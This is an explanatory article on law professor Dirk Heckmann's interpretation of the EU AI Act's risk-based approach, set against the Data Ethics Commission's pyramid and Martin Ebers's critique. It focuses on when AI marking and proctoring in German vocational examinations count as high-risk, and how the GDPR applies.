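# Dirk Heckmann on the EU AI Act and risk-based AI regulation

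## Who Dirk Heckmann is and what the AI Act does

Dirk Heckmann is a German professor of public law who specialises in the law of digital technology. He holds the Chair of Law and Security in Digital Transformation at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and is a part-time judge of the Bavarian Constitutional Court. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general statute on artificial intelligence. Its German name is the KI-Verordnung, or KI-VO. The Act follows a risk-based approach, meaning that legal duties depend on the harm a use of AI could do, not on the technology itself. Most of Heckmann's known writing on the Act concerns examinations and education, and he wrote most of it with colleagues.

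### Career

Heckmann came to internet law early, giving his first lecture on it in 1997 to the computer science faculty at the University of Passau, where he held a chair of public law, security law and internet law from 1996 to 2019. These details come from *Digitalisation is shaking the law to its foundations*, a portrait on the website of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), where he sits on the board of directors. He has been a constitutional judge since 2003 and moved to the Munich chair in 2019. In 2020 he founded the TUM Center for Digital Public Services, which works on the legal side of digital government.

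He was also a member of the Data Ethics Commission, an expert body appointed by the German federal government. The commission reported in 2019, and its proposals included a pyramid that ranked AI uses by potential harm. In a portrait from his time as a member, he warned against "total digital surveillance" but also said that analyzing large amounts of data in health care could benefit everyone.

German lawyers know Heckmann best for the *juris Praxiskommentar Internetrecht*, a legal commentary. In Germany, commentaries explain statutes provision by provision, and courts and practitioners rely on them heavily. Heckmann's bidt profile page, *Prof. Dr. Dirk Heckmann*, describes this one as the German standard work on digitalisation law. Since the seventh edition in 2021, he has edited it with Anne Paschke, a law professor at TU Braunschweig and one of his co-authors on AI.

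### How the Act works

The Act covers "AI systems", which it defines broadly as machine-based systems that work with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after their first use, and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It does not apply to military systems, systems that serve only research, or people who use AI privately. In their legal opinion on AI in vocational training, Heckmann, Paschke and Rachut (2026) describe the Act as product-safety law at its core, which controls access to the market through requirements, conformity checks and market surveillance. The Act supplements this core with rules on fundamental rights, transparency and governance.

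*AI Act der Europäischen Union*, an introduction by the German AI expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, sorts AI systems under the Act into four groups.

**Prohibited uses.** The Act bans marketing or using systems whose risk the legislature considered unacceptable. These include systems that manipulate or exploit people, and "social scoring", which rates people's social behaviour using data from unrelated contexts. The Act also bans real-time biometric identification in public, with exceptions. For instance, police may use it to look for a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack if a court or authority has approved it beforehand. Heckmann and colleagues also consider covert tracking of learners' behaviour or emotions during examinations prohibited.

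**High-risk systems** are lawful, but only under strict duties. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to, such as a surgical robot (Article 6(1) and Annex I), or because of its intended use, such as sorting job applications, judging creditworthiness or checking travel documents (Article 6(2) and Annex III). Point 3 of Annex III covers education and vocational training, including the marking of examinations. Article 6(3) excludes a system from the class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision.

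**Systems with transparency duties** fall under Article 50. People must be able to tell when they are talking to a machine and when a machine generated an image, recording or video. A chatbot that advises trainees on courses is a typical case.

**Minimal-risk systems.** Most AI falls here, from video games to word processing, and the Act attaches no special duties to it.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules on documentation and copyright, with stricter ones for the most powerful. Fines for serious breaches of the Act can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

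The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. In Heckmann and colleagues' examples from vocational training, a software company that sells a marking tool is a provider, and a chamber of industry and commerce that marks examinations with it is a deployer. They add a third group, "users", meaning the individual teachers, examiners and clerks who work with the tool but do not decide whether the institution uses it or on what terms.

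Most of the duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider. The provider must manage risks over the system's whole life (Article 9) and train and test it on data that are relevant, representative and as free as possible of bias (Article 10). It must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and supply usable instructions. Article 14 requires human oversight, which means people must be able to correct the system, override it or switch it off. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must assess whether it meets these requirements. The provider can usually do this itself, but Plattform Lernende Systeme notes that an outside testing body must take part for biometric systems and where no harmonised technical standards exist. The provider then issues a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and, for stand-alone systems, registers the system in an EU database.

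A deployer must use the system for the provider's intended purpose, assign competent staff to oversee it, monitor the quality of input data, and report serious incidents. Heckmann and colleagues conclude that an examining body therefore cannot pass or fail a candidate on an AI assessment that no human has checked. They also warn that a deployer who uses a system for a different purpose can become a provider, with all of a provider's duties. A chamber would run that risk if it used a tool sold for practice tests to mark final examinations.

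### From proposal to law

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Ebert and Spiecker genannt Döhmann, in *Die EU als Trendsetter weltweiter KI-Regulierung*, called it unique in the world, as the EU's data protection regulation had been, because it set out to regulate a new technology while it was still developing. The European Parliament settled its negotiating position on 14 June 2023. Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, negotiated until they reached agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024.

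The legislature set the AI Act's duties to apply in stages after the Act entered into force, with 2 August 2026 as the general date. It changed this timetable shortly before that date.

### The Digital Omnibus and the dates that apply now

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its final position on 16 June 2026, after agreeing the text with the Council. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

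| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, AI literacy duty, original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance, penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | General date, including the transparency duties of Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI-made intimate and child abuse material; end of the transition period for marking the output of older generative systems |
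| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including education (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The rules that took effect in August 2025 were the first to come with sanctions, as Kempe-Müller and Wybitul pointed out in *Ein bedeutender Schritt in der KI-Regulierung* (2025). Member states also had to name their supervisory authorities by then, but Germany missed the deadline, according to the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*.

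As of December 2026, the Act's prohibitions, literacy duty, transparency duties and rules for general-purpose models apply, but its core duties for high-risk systems do not. The European Union justified the delay by saying that the technical standards providers need to show compliance were late, as were the national authorities. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Peter Norwood of the advocacy group Finance Watch called the Commission's proposal a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy and predicted that it would harm consumers, for example when a biased model denies them a loan. Euronews listed school examinations among the affected uses. Candidates whose work an AI system marks will wait sixteen months longer for the Act's rules on data quality and human oversight, but data protection law and examination law still protect them in the meantime.

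A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit was sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer have until 2 August 2030 to comply. This deadline could matter a good deal for state examinations if the bodies that hold them count as public authorities for this purpose.

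The amendments also changed some of the Act's substantive rules. They added prohibitions on systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. These prohibitions apply even to providers who never intended such results, if their systems produce them foreseeably and reproducibly because they lack reasonable safeguards. The amendments gave providers and deployers wider permission to process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Machinery is now largely regulated by its own sectoral law instead of the Act. Providers who rely on the Article 6(3) exemption must still document their assessment and register the system, but they now have to submit less information to the register.

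Two statements in the opinion by Heckmann and colleagues are now out of date. They give 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk rules, which was the law when they finished the text in March 2026, while the Omnibus was still under negotiation. For vocational training, the date is now 2 December 2027. They also describe the old version of Article 4, which required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026, providers and deployers have only had to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, and the article expressly exempts them from guaranteeing a particular level. The Act is therefore weaker on this point than Heckmann and colleagues assumed when they treated trained staff as a mandatory precondition for using AI in vocational training.

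### Heckmann's writings on AI

The earliest item is the bidt portrait. It is undated, but it mentions a government hackathon of March 2020, and in it Heckmann describes an AI law as something people keep demanding, so it probably predates the Commission's draft. He was sceptical and asked what such a law should contain. There is no known interview, commentary chapter or statement by Heckmann on the 2021 proposal or the 2024 adoption.

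ChatGPT led Heckmann to write about a more specific subject, AI in examinations and education. In March 2023 he published an article with Jan Gogoll and Alexander Pretschner in a special supplement of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, which the university's catalogue mediaTUM lists as *Endlich neue Prüfungen dank ChatGPT!* ("New examinations at last, thanks to ChatGPT!"). In 2024 he published a longer article with the lawyer Sarah Rachut on how universities can hold legally sound examinations "with and despite" generative AI. His talks cover some of the same topics, and his bidt profile also lists several on AI agents, including one on whether their use in public administration is a "Kafkaesque development". *Rechtsfragen des KI-Einsatzes in Ausbildungsprüfungen* (Heckmann, 2025), a set of slides on AI in training examinations, covers, among other things, the data protection and security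 problems of letting candidates sit an examination on their own computers. His 2026 journal article with Carolin Fuß and Pascal Bronner discusses legal questions about AI in schools and universities.

The 2026 opinion is the fullest source for Heckmann's reading of the finished Act. Heckmann, Paschke and Rachut wrote it for VDI/VDE-IT, which manages a digital education programme for the federal education ministry, and TU Braunschweig's law institute published it in April 2026. The three share responsibility for the whole text, so no passage can be attributed to Heckmann alone. They thank representatives of the chambers of industry and commerce for "substantial" input on the law and practice of examinations. The chambers know that practice well, but they are also the deployers whose duties the opinion sets out, and they have an interest in how wide the high-risk class is.

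## Whether AI should be regulated by use and level of risk

In the bidt portrait, Heckmann asked what an AI law should contain and explained his doubt by calling regulations "snapshots". He said that law tends to persist and nobody can keep changing the legal system, while the internet and AI are highly dynamic.

Heckmann did not reject legislation, but he wanted it to take "agile forms". His one example was guidelines for technical standards, which industry representatives, technical experts and IT lawyers could develop together on collaboration platforms. The guidelines would ensure that automated processes reflect the political will and all legal requirements. This fits his broader view in the portrait that technology is taking over some of the work of law. An upload filter, for instance, stops a copyright infringement before it happens, whereas a court could only respond afterwards. He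 thinks such filters raise legal and ethical problems of their own, but concludes that lawyers should help design systems instead of only judging the results.

The portrait contains only a few sentences on this and leaves hard questions open, such as who gets a seat on the platform and what happens when participants disagree. The AI Act later took a similar approach, in which European standards bodies write technical standards for high-risk systems and providers can show compliance by following them. Those standards came late and helped to delay the high-risk rules, so in this case at least, joint standard-setting was slower than the legislation.

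### The Data Ethics Commission's pyramid

Heckmann had already sat on the Data Ethics Commission, which answered his question in some detail. In its opinion of 23 October 2019, the commission called for an EU regulation on algorithmic systems, with general rules for all sectors and more specific laws underneath (Data Ethics Commission, 2019). The German version, published under the name Datenethikkommission, lists sixteen members. Besides academics, they included the federal data protection commissioner, the president of the Federation of German Industries, the head of the national consumer federation and an adviser at the European Commission. The opinion is a collective text and does not record which parts Heckmann wrote or argued for.

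The commission's basic rule is that requirements should become stricter as the potential for harm grows. It measured that potential by combining the likelihood of harm with its severity. Severity depends on the rights at stake, the damage to each person, the number of people affected and the damage to society, which can exceed the sum of the individual cases. Likelihood depends on factors such as the algorithm's role in the decision and whether its effects are reversible. Whether the state or a private company runs the system can also matter, as can the company's market power. The commission wanted the assessment to cover the training data and the people involved as well as the software.

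The result is a "criticality pyramid" with five levels, numbered from the bottom:

| Level | Potential for harm | Measures the commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Published risk assessment, transparency duties, checks after the fact |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, for example, a live interface through which authorities can monitor the system continuously |
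| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban |

Like the commission's scheme, the AI Act bans systems at the highest level of risk and leaves those at the lowest unrestricted, but the two differ on the levels in between. The commission thought licensing by a supervisory authority could be justified from level 3 upward, while the Act lets most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance. The commission also asked the legislature to write a general test with criteria for determining how critical a system is, whereas the Act mostly uses a list.

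In its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020), the German digital industry association Bitkom complained that the scheme assigned a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine. It argued that such general regulation would create bureaucracy that helped nobody and could undermine the government's own strategy for promoting AI. This is an unfair description of the proposed duties, since a drinks machine would presumably sit on level 1, where no special duties apply. July 2021 slides on the commission's position, published by IRDT (2021), a law and digitalisation institute in Trier, state that most algorithmic systems need no regulation. Bitkom has a better point about scope, because a scheme that covers every algorithm requires someone to decide whether each one is harmless.

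The commission's plan fits with Heckmann's doubts in the portrait better than it first seems. The commission wanted legislation open enough to keep working when technology and business models change quickly. It recommended that the government look at co-regulation, in which the state and industry share the task of making rules, and it considered technical standards from accredited bodies a sensible middle way between state regulation and pure self-regulation. These are close to the tools Heckmann named, but the commission wanted them alongside a binding EU regulation, which Heckmann does not mention in his few sentences in the portrait.

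### What counts as AI

A law on AI has to define AI, and Heckmann has written about this problem several times. In *Einführung*, an introductory text on AI in academia, Heckmann and Rachut (2024) note that although several definitions exist, it often remains unclear what AI is and how it differs from ordinary information technology.

In their 2024 article on university examinations, the same two authors go further and advise universities against putting any legal definition of AI into their examination rules. Neither researchers nor legal practitioners, they argue, have agreed on a definition that covers everything essential and still separates AI from related software. In their view, even the AI Act lacks such a definition. They suggest that universities instead regulate "technical aids", a category that already exists in examination law. A university can then specify which aids a candidate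 may use without first deciding whether a particular program is intelligent.

The Data Ethics Commission had avoided the problem in a similar way. It described AI only loosely and aimed its rules at "algorithmic systems", which include AI. This gave the rules the very broad scope that Bitkom attacked.

By 2026 the Act was in force, and Heckmann and colleagues use its definition of an AI system in their opinion on vocational training. They stress that an AI system does more than calculate, and that candidates usually have to produce the same kinds of output in examinations as those listed in the Act. When they quote the definition, they leave out the part about adapting after first use. The omission hardly matters, because the word "may" in that part means that a system that never adapts can still qualify.

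Autonomy is the difficult part of the Act's definition of AI, which refers to "varying levels" of autonomy but sets no minimum. Heckmann and colleagues call the definition imperfect, and they call the question of how much autonomy makes a program AI an "inherent risk" that people who design examinations have to live with. As a rough dividing line, they count simple spell checkers, calculators and search engines as conventional tools because these follow rules or help people find information, whereas a generative model acts as a "co-author".

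That line works for a pocket calculator, but many products now fall on both sides of it, such as a search engine that writes its own summary of the results. The opinion does not resolve such cases, and the Act's recitals help only a little. They exclude systems that only execute rules written by people, but include some logic-based systems that draw inferences from knowledge people have encoded. Heckmann's position has therefore changed less than it might appear. In 2024 he and Rachut thought the definition was not sharp, and in 2026 he and his colleagues still think so, although they now have to advise chambers that are bound by it.

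### How the 2026 opinion reads the Act

Heckmann and colleagues call the Act's approach "consistently" risk-based. They say the legislature deliberately attached the rules to specific uses instead of regulating AI as a technology across the board. An institution should therefore ask how it will use a system and for what purpose, since the mere presence of AI determines very little about which rules apply. In their example, a company that develops emotion recognition for use on examination candidates faces much stricter law than a chamber that uses AI to administer courses.

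This is why they can describe the Act as product safety law with added protection for fundamental rights. As with a machine or a toy, the provider states what the product is for, tests it against requirements and puts it on the market. The fundamental rights part affects which purposes count as dangerous. A marking tool cannot injure anyone physically, but it can deprive somebody of a career, so they think this use deserves strict rules. By contrast, they do not regard the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as product safety law. It protects a fundamental right directly and applies alongside the Act.

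They then sort AI in vocational training into five levels. They number them from the top, the reverse of the Data Ethics Commission's order.

| Level | Class | Examples from vocational training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unacceptable risk | Systems that manipulate learners or undermine their freedom to decide |
| 2 | High risk | Admission to examinations, automated or partly automated marking, sorting people into categories for funding or retraining |
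| 3 | Limited risk | General-purpose AI models, with and without systemic risk |
| 4 | Risk from lack of transparency | Chatbots that advise learners, automated assistants |
| 5 | Minimal or no risk | Word processing, scheduling, simple analysis without personal data |

Most of this follows the Act closely. For level 2 they add a piece of practical advice: a training body should consider whether the advantages of a high-risk system justify the considerable resources it will need to run one lawfully. They do not tell chambers to avoid such systems, and they think these could make procedures more efficient and more objective. (The opinion also contains a separate five-level scheme of its own for examinations.)

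The pyramid makes the Act look more flexible than it is. Heckmann and colleagues write that a system's concrete function, purpose and effect decide how the law treats it. For high-risk uses in education, though, the legislature has already made most of that decision by listing them in Annex III. An institution that believes its marking tool is harmless can place it lower on the pyramid only by showing that the tool meets the conditions of the Article 6(3) exemption.

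### General-purpose models

Level 3, which covers general-purpose AI models, is the weakest part of the pyramid. The other four levels rank AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or marking tools, by what people use them for. A general-purpose model is a trained component that can be built into many products, so it has no single use. The same language model could run a course adviser on level 4, a writing aid on level 5 and a marking tool on level 2.

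The Act therefore deals with these models separately, in Chapter V. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Heckmann and colleagues report both routes correctly, but "limited risk" is a strange label for such models. The Act defines systemic risk by effects on the EU market or by harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers must do far more than tell users that they are talking to a machine. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

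Heckmann had described this part of the law more accurately two years earlier. In their 2024 article on university examinations, he and Rachut explained that an interim draft of the Act had dealt with generative AI in Articles 28a and 28b, which centred on "foundation models". The final text replaced these with rules on "general purpose AI models", and they wrote that it created a separate risk level for models with systemic risk. They also advised universities to word their own rules to allow for further change. The episode supports Heckmann's old worry about snapshots, since the legislature had to rework both the concept and the rules during the negotiations.

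The mislabelled level matters to a chamber of industry and commerce only if someone relies on the table alone. If a chamber uses a general-purpose chatbot to mark examinations, the high-risk rules are the ones to check, because under the opinion's own principle the purpose determines the risk. Someone reading only the table might conclude that the risk is limited, because the model behind the chatbot is on level 3. The model's developer also has duties under Chapter V, but these do not replace the duties that come with the use.

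The timetable has also made the label less apt. The European Commission could not enforce Chapter V until a year after it took effect. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and order providers to reduce risks or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The core duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so for now the models on the opinion's "limited risk" level are subject to stricter enforceable duties than the marking tools on the level above.

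### Ebers's case that the Act is not truly risk-based

The legal scholar Martin Ebers agrees with Heckmann and colleagues that AI should be regulated by risk, but he denies that the Act does this. He argues that a truly risk-based law would weigh benefits against risks, base its categories on evidence, treat technologies with equivalent effects alike, keep burdens proportionate and allow for correction when an assessment turns out to be wrong. He finds that the Act falls short on most of these points, and several of his criticisms apply directly to the 2026 opinion.

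Ebers's strongest criticism is of the closed list. The Act lists typical dangerous uses in advance instead of requiring an assessment of how dangerous each system is, and a provider whose system falls under one of those uses must show that it is harmless. Ebers gives as examples tools that find duplicates in a dataset or improve the language of a text. The exemption may cover them, but the provider still has to document why. Meanwhile, a risky health application that does not count as a medical device can escape almost all duties. If he is right, "consistently" is the wrong word for the Act's approach. But he undervalues one advantage of the list. A chamber with no technical staff can look up whether marking is on it, whereas an open test like the one the Data Ethics Commission wanted would require a risk assessment first.

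Ebers also thinks the definition of AI covers almost all software. Because the Act sets no minimum level of autonomy, even predictable programs can face duties that the legislature designed for machine learning. Heckmann and colleagues see the same gap but draw the milder conclusion that examining bodies must plan for uncertainty. "Almost all" is too strong, because a recital excludes software that only executes human-written rules. But the uncertainty still burdens the providers and institutions that have to classify their software.

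A deeper disagreement concerns fundamental rights. The EU has no general power to harmonise human rights law, so it based the Act on its power over the internal market. Ebers argues that the resulting product safety approach is poorly suited to protecting rights. Risk analysis measures harm across society as a whole, so it can allow serious harm to a few people if the total seems tolerable. For example, a marking tool could have a low average error rate and still fail some candidates because of bias. Rights protect each person, and he says they follow a binary logic, in which conduct is either lawful or unlawful.

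Ebers's argument that a right is either violated or not proves less than he suggests. A court must ultimately decide whether a violation occurred, but German constitutional lawyers routinely ask how severe an interference is before answering that question. Heckmann and colleagues also consider severity when they say that parliament must decide matters that affect fundamental rights particularly strongly. The point about averages is stronger. Heckmann and colleagues would have to answer that, besides the Act, the candidate can invoke data protection law, examination law and the constitution.

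That answer raises another of Ebers's complaints, the double burden of complying with both the GDPR and the Act. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions, while the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the two rules have different conditions and consequences. Heckmann and colleagues treat the laws as complementary and tell training bodies to comply with both. The overlap gives candidates more protection but also gives chambers more work, and it is hard to see how to keep that protection without some of the extra work.

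Ebers compares the Act with EU law on medical devices, which accepts some risks if the benefits outweigh them. An opaque diagnostic system may be more accurate than a transparent one, and he finds it unclear whether the Act allows giving up transparency for accuracy. The same question could arise if a tool marked exams more consistently than human examiners but nobody could fully explain its grades. Heckmann and colleagues recognise that AI might make examinations more objective, but this does not affect where they place the tool in their pyramid. The only weighing they ask for is by the chamber, which should compare the tool's advantages with the cost of compliance.

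Ebers objects to the compute threshold for general-purpose models. He argues that risk also depends on a model's design, training and context, and that smaller models can be as risky as larger ones. He also says that France and Germany lobbied for a threshold that their start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would fall below. Heckmann and colleagues report the figure without asking whether it measures risk. The Commission can designate models on other grounds, which weakens the objection about smaller models, but only if the Commission uses that power.

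Ebers also says that the Commission had little empirical evidence for its risk categories and relied on public consultations, and that the final list was a political compromise. These criticisms do not affect the opinion, because Heckmann and colleagues were advising people who must apply the list, whatever its origins.

Ebers wants to adjust how the Act works within its existing framework. The Act allows the Commission to amend Annex III, adjust the exemption and change the compute threshold, but only the legislature can change the definition of AI. Ebers wants the Commission to use its powers, together with guidelines, on the basis of evidence and with benefits as a separate criterion. These powers are faster to use than passing a new statute, and they come close to the "agile forms" that Heckmann asked for in the portrait. They also shift decisions about people's rights from elected legislators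 to the Commission. Ebers notes this concern in relation to Annex III, and EU law addresses it only in part, by reserving the essential elements of an act for the legislature.

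## When AI in examinations counts as high-risk

Point 3 of Annex III lists four kinds of high-risk system in education and vocational training: those that decide on admission or assign people to institutions, those that evaluate learning outcomes, those that assess what level of education suits a person, and those that monitor tests for prohibited behaviour. Straub (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der beruflichen Bildung*, notes that an admissions system can fall under point 3 even if a person formally makes the decision, as long as the decision is in fact based on the AI's assessment. Straub's paper comes from VDI/VDE-IT, which also commissioned the 2026 opinion.

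### What the duties mean for an examining body

Heckmann and colleagues apply the Act's general duties to examinations. As part of risk management, the provider of a marking tool must look for wrong marks that discriminate against some candidates. The training data must not systematically disadvantage candidates from particular age groups, educational routes or occupational backgrounds. The provider's other duties, such as documentation and conformity assessment, are the same as for any high-risk system.

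A chamber that deploys the tool needs a procedure to filter out incomplete scripts and outdated candidate data before they reach the system, and must promptly tell the provider about serious faults, such as systematic mismarking. Straub also lists a fundamental rights impact assessment as a consequence of high-risk status, but the opinion does not include it in its account of deployers' duties.

All this is expensive, and the opinion includes a chapter on avoiding the high-risk classification. It advises using AI only to support or prepare an assessment and having an examiner check the content afterwards.

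### The Article 6(3) exemption

The Act does not define the "significant risk" that rules out the exemption, but it names four conditions under which a system counts as having no material influence on a decision. At least one must hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as planning rooms or transcribing a recorded examination.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed. For instance, it could make the wording of an examiner's comments more uniform after the examiner has marked the scripts.
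- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. A chamber could use such a system to find examination boards with unusual failure rates.
- It prepares an assessment, for example by extracting relevant passages from a project report before an examiner reads it.

Heckmann and colleagues treat this list as closed, though they note that some commentators disagree. They read it narrowly because it is an exception. The provider, who defines the system's purpose, makes the initial classification.

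Their main test is whether the AI affects the content of the decision. Sorting scripts by candidate number does not, but sorting them by what the candidates wrote might. By this test, one of their own examples is doubtful. They count AI-drafted feedback on learners' work as a narrow procedural task if staff treat it only as a draft, but such feedback is all about content and would fit better as preparation for an assessment.

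AI that polishes an examiner's comments or looks for odd patterns in past grades is used after a person has made the risky decision, but AI that prepares an assessment can steer a person who has yet to decide. Heckmann and colleagues expect providers to rely on this condition most often, and they warn against using it to get around the Act. In their view, the AI's influence is material if it shapes the criteria on which the decision depends, if an examiner simply copies an AI-calculated percentage of correct answers into the final grade, or if the examiner's judgment suffers from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without thinking it through.

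A system that meets one of the conditions for exemption is still high-risk if it profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Heckmann and colleagues apply this rule to tutoring systems that track a learner's progress. If a teacher can see the results and uses them for a grade, the system is high-risk and cannot be exempted.

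The opinion does not address whether an AI that judges the quality of a candidate's essay is also profiling that candidate. The definition of profiling is broad enough to make this a serious question. If it is profiling, the exemption would not cover AI that comments on the substance of an essay, and much of the opinion's advice on preparatory marking would be wrong.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the Schufa judgment

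Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects for them. Failing an examination is such an effect. Heckmann and colleagues read the article as a prohibition, which binds the examining body even if no candidate objects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation permits with suitable safeguards. Heckmann and colleagues rule out consent in examinations because the examining body has so much more power than the candidate. In their view, only the legislature could allow fully automated examination decisions, and they think it is unlikely to.

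A decision is no longer solely automated once a person with the necessary expertise and authority has checked its substance. Signing off the result or making spot checks is not enough. The examiner may still reach the same result as the machine.

The EU Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in its judgment of 7 December 2023 on Schufa, a German credit agency (case C-634/21). Schufa scores how likely a person is to meet payment obligations and passes the score to lenders, who decide whether to grant the loan. As Heckmann and colleagues explain, the court held that producing and passing on the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender's decision depends decisively on it. By the same reasoning, an AI's suggested mark could be an automated decision even though an examiner signs the certificate.

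The judgment concerns the GDPR and does not interpret the AI Act. Heckmann and colleagues think both laws raise the question of how far the machine's output shapes the human decision, but they insist that the standards differ. Article 22 of the GDPR in principle prohibits decisions that rest solely or decisively on automated processing. Article 6(3) of the AI Act only determines how a system is classified, which depends on whether its influence is material, and that seems a lower threshold. A marking aid could therefore comply with Article 22 because an examiner reviews every mark, and still influence the marks enough to be high-risk.

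They reason that a system that qualifies for the exemption cannot involve profiling, and that Article 22 therefore does not apply to it. This step fails because Article 22 also covers automated decisions without profiling, as their own discussion of multiple-choice tests assumes.

### Three cases

Ordinary software for marking multiple-choice tests compares the candidate's crosses with an answer key. It was not trained on data and leaves no room for interpretation, so Heckmann and colleagues conclude that it is not an AI system and the Act does not apply. The GDPR and examination law still apply. German vocational training law expressly permits automated evaluation of such tests if a panel has fixed the correct answers beforehand.

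The result changes if the software uses AI to interpret unclear handwriting or crossed-out answers, or if it adapts the difficulty of the questions during the test. It also changes if the same system marks free-text answers. Heckmann and colleagues then consider the whole system high-risk, and they advise chambers to check in the technical documentation whether the marking logic consists only of fixed rules. They may be too strict about handwriting recognition. The Act's recitals list turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and reading a cross off a page is much like that. But a misread cross can deprive a candidate of the point that decides the exam result.

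An AI system that marks essays is high-risk in principle because it evaluates learning outcomes. If it determines the grade itself, no exemption applies. If it only summarises the text, analyses the structure of the argument or finds formal defects, Heckmann and colleagues normally regard it as preparatory and therefore exempt. A system that comments on the substance can also be exempt, but the more extensively it assesses the content, the more likely it is to influence the examiner materially.

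This is hard to apply in practice because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the provider sets before any examiner has used it, while the opinion's answer depends partly on how carefully examiners work. A tool sold as a preparatory aid could be formally exempt even if tired examiners accept nearly all its suggestions. Heckmann and colleagues see this danger and say that chambers must take concrete precautions to stop preparatory marking from turning into full marking, but they do not specify the precautions. Examiners could record their own provisional mark before they see the machine's, which would protect their independence but use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

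Proctoring software supervises candidates during examinations, especially ones they take at home. It may check their identity, monitor their screens, follow their eye movements, listen for noises and flag unusual behaviour. Heckmann and colleagues class it as high-risk in principle, because Annex III expressly covers it. They would allow the exemption only if the software merely records or displays anomalies and a person investigates each suspicion independently. They doubt that this happens often, because examiners use these tools to get a first judgment about cheating.

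Even this narrow exemption may not cover software that analyses a candidate's gaze for signs of cheating. Such software evaluates the candidate's behaviour, which is part of the GDPR's definition of profiling. If this counts as profiling, the exemption does not apply, however carefully the examiner follows up. The rule is stricter for tools that infer fear or other emotions from a candidate's face or voice. As Straub explains, the Act bans them in educational institutions, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

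Heckmann had been more sceptical about monitoring in his 2024 article with Rachut on university examinations. They called it legally very problematic because it intrudes deeply on fundamental rights and would need its own statutory basis. They also argued that a university cannot base a decision on a "cheating score" that nobody can retrace.

### The five-level scheme

Heckmann and colleagues sort AI uses in examinations into five levels. Unlike their general pyramid, this scheme combines the AI Act with data protection and examination law. They offer it as initial guidance before a full legal check.

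| Level | Role of the AI | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peripheral support; legally unproblematic | Brainstorming topics, ideas for new formats, anonymous statistics |
| 2 | Help with design; low criticality | Drafting questions and model answers under full human control, transcribing oral examinations |
| 3 | Contribution to the result, with full human responsibility; medium criticality | Preparatory marking in which examiners check every assessment |
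| 4 | Partial delegation in practice; high criticality | Preparatory marking with only superficial or spot checks |
| 5 | Delegation of the decision; very high criticality | Fully automated marking, or human approval as a mere formality |

Essay marking can fall on level 3, 4 or 5, depending on what the examiner does with the output. The high-risk class starts at level 4, because Heckmann and colleagues think the exemption no longer applies once examiners adopt large parts of the AI's marking unchecked. At that point the chamber also needs an express legal basis under Article 22. Conventional multiple-choice marking is outside the scheme, even though no person marks the individual answers, because the software is not AI. An automated mark may therefore fall on the most critical level or outside the scheme, depending on how the software produced it, which is odd from the candidate's point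 of view.

The scheme has no example for proctoring. By its criteria, software that only flags anomalies for independent investigation would belong on level 3, and software whose flags examiners largely accept on level 4. Heckmann and colleagues leave out uses that are unlawful from the start, such as emotion recognition during examinations.

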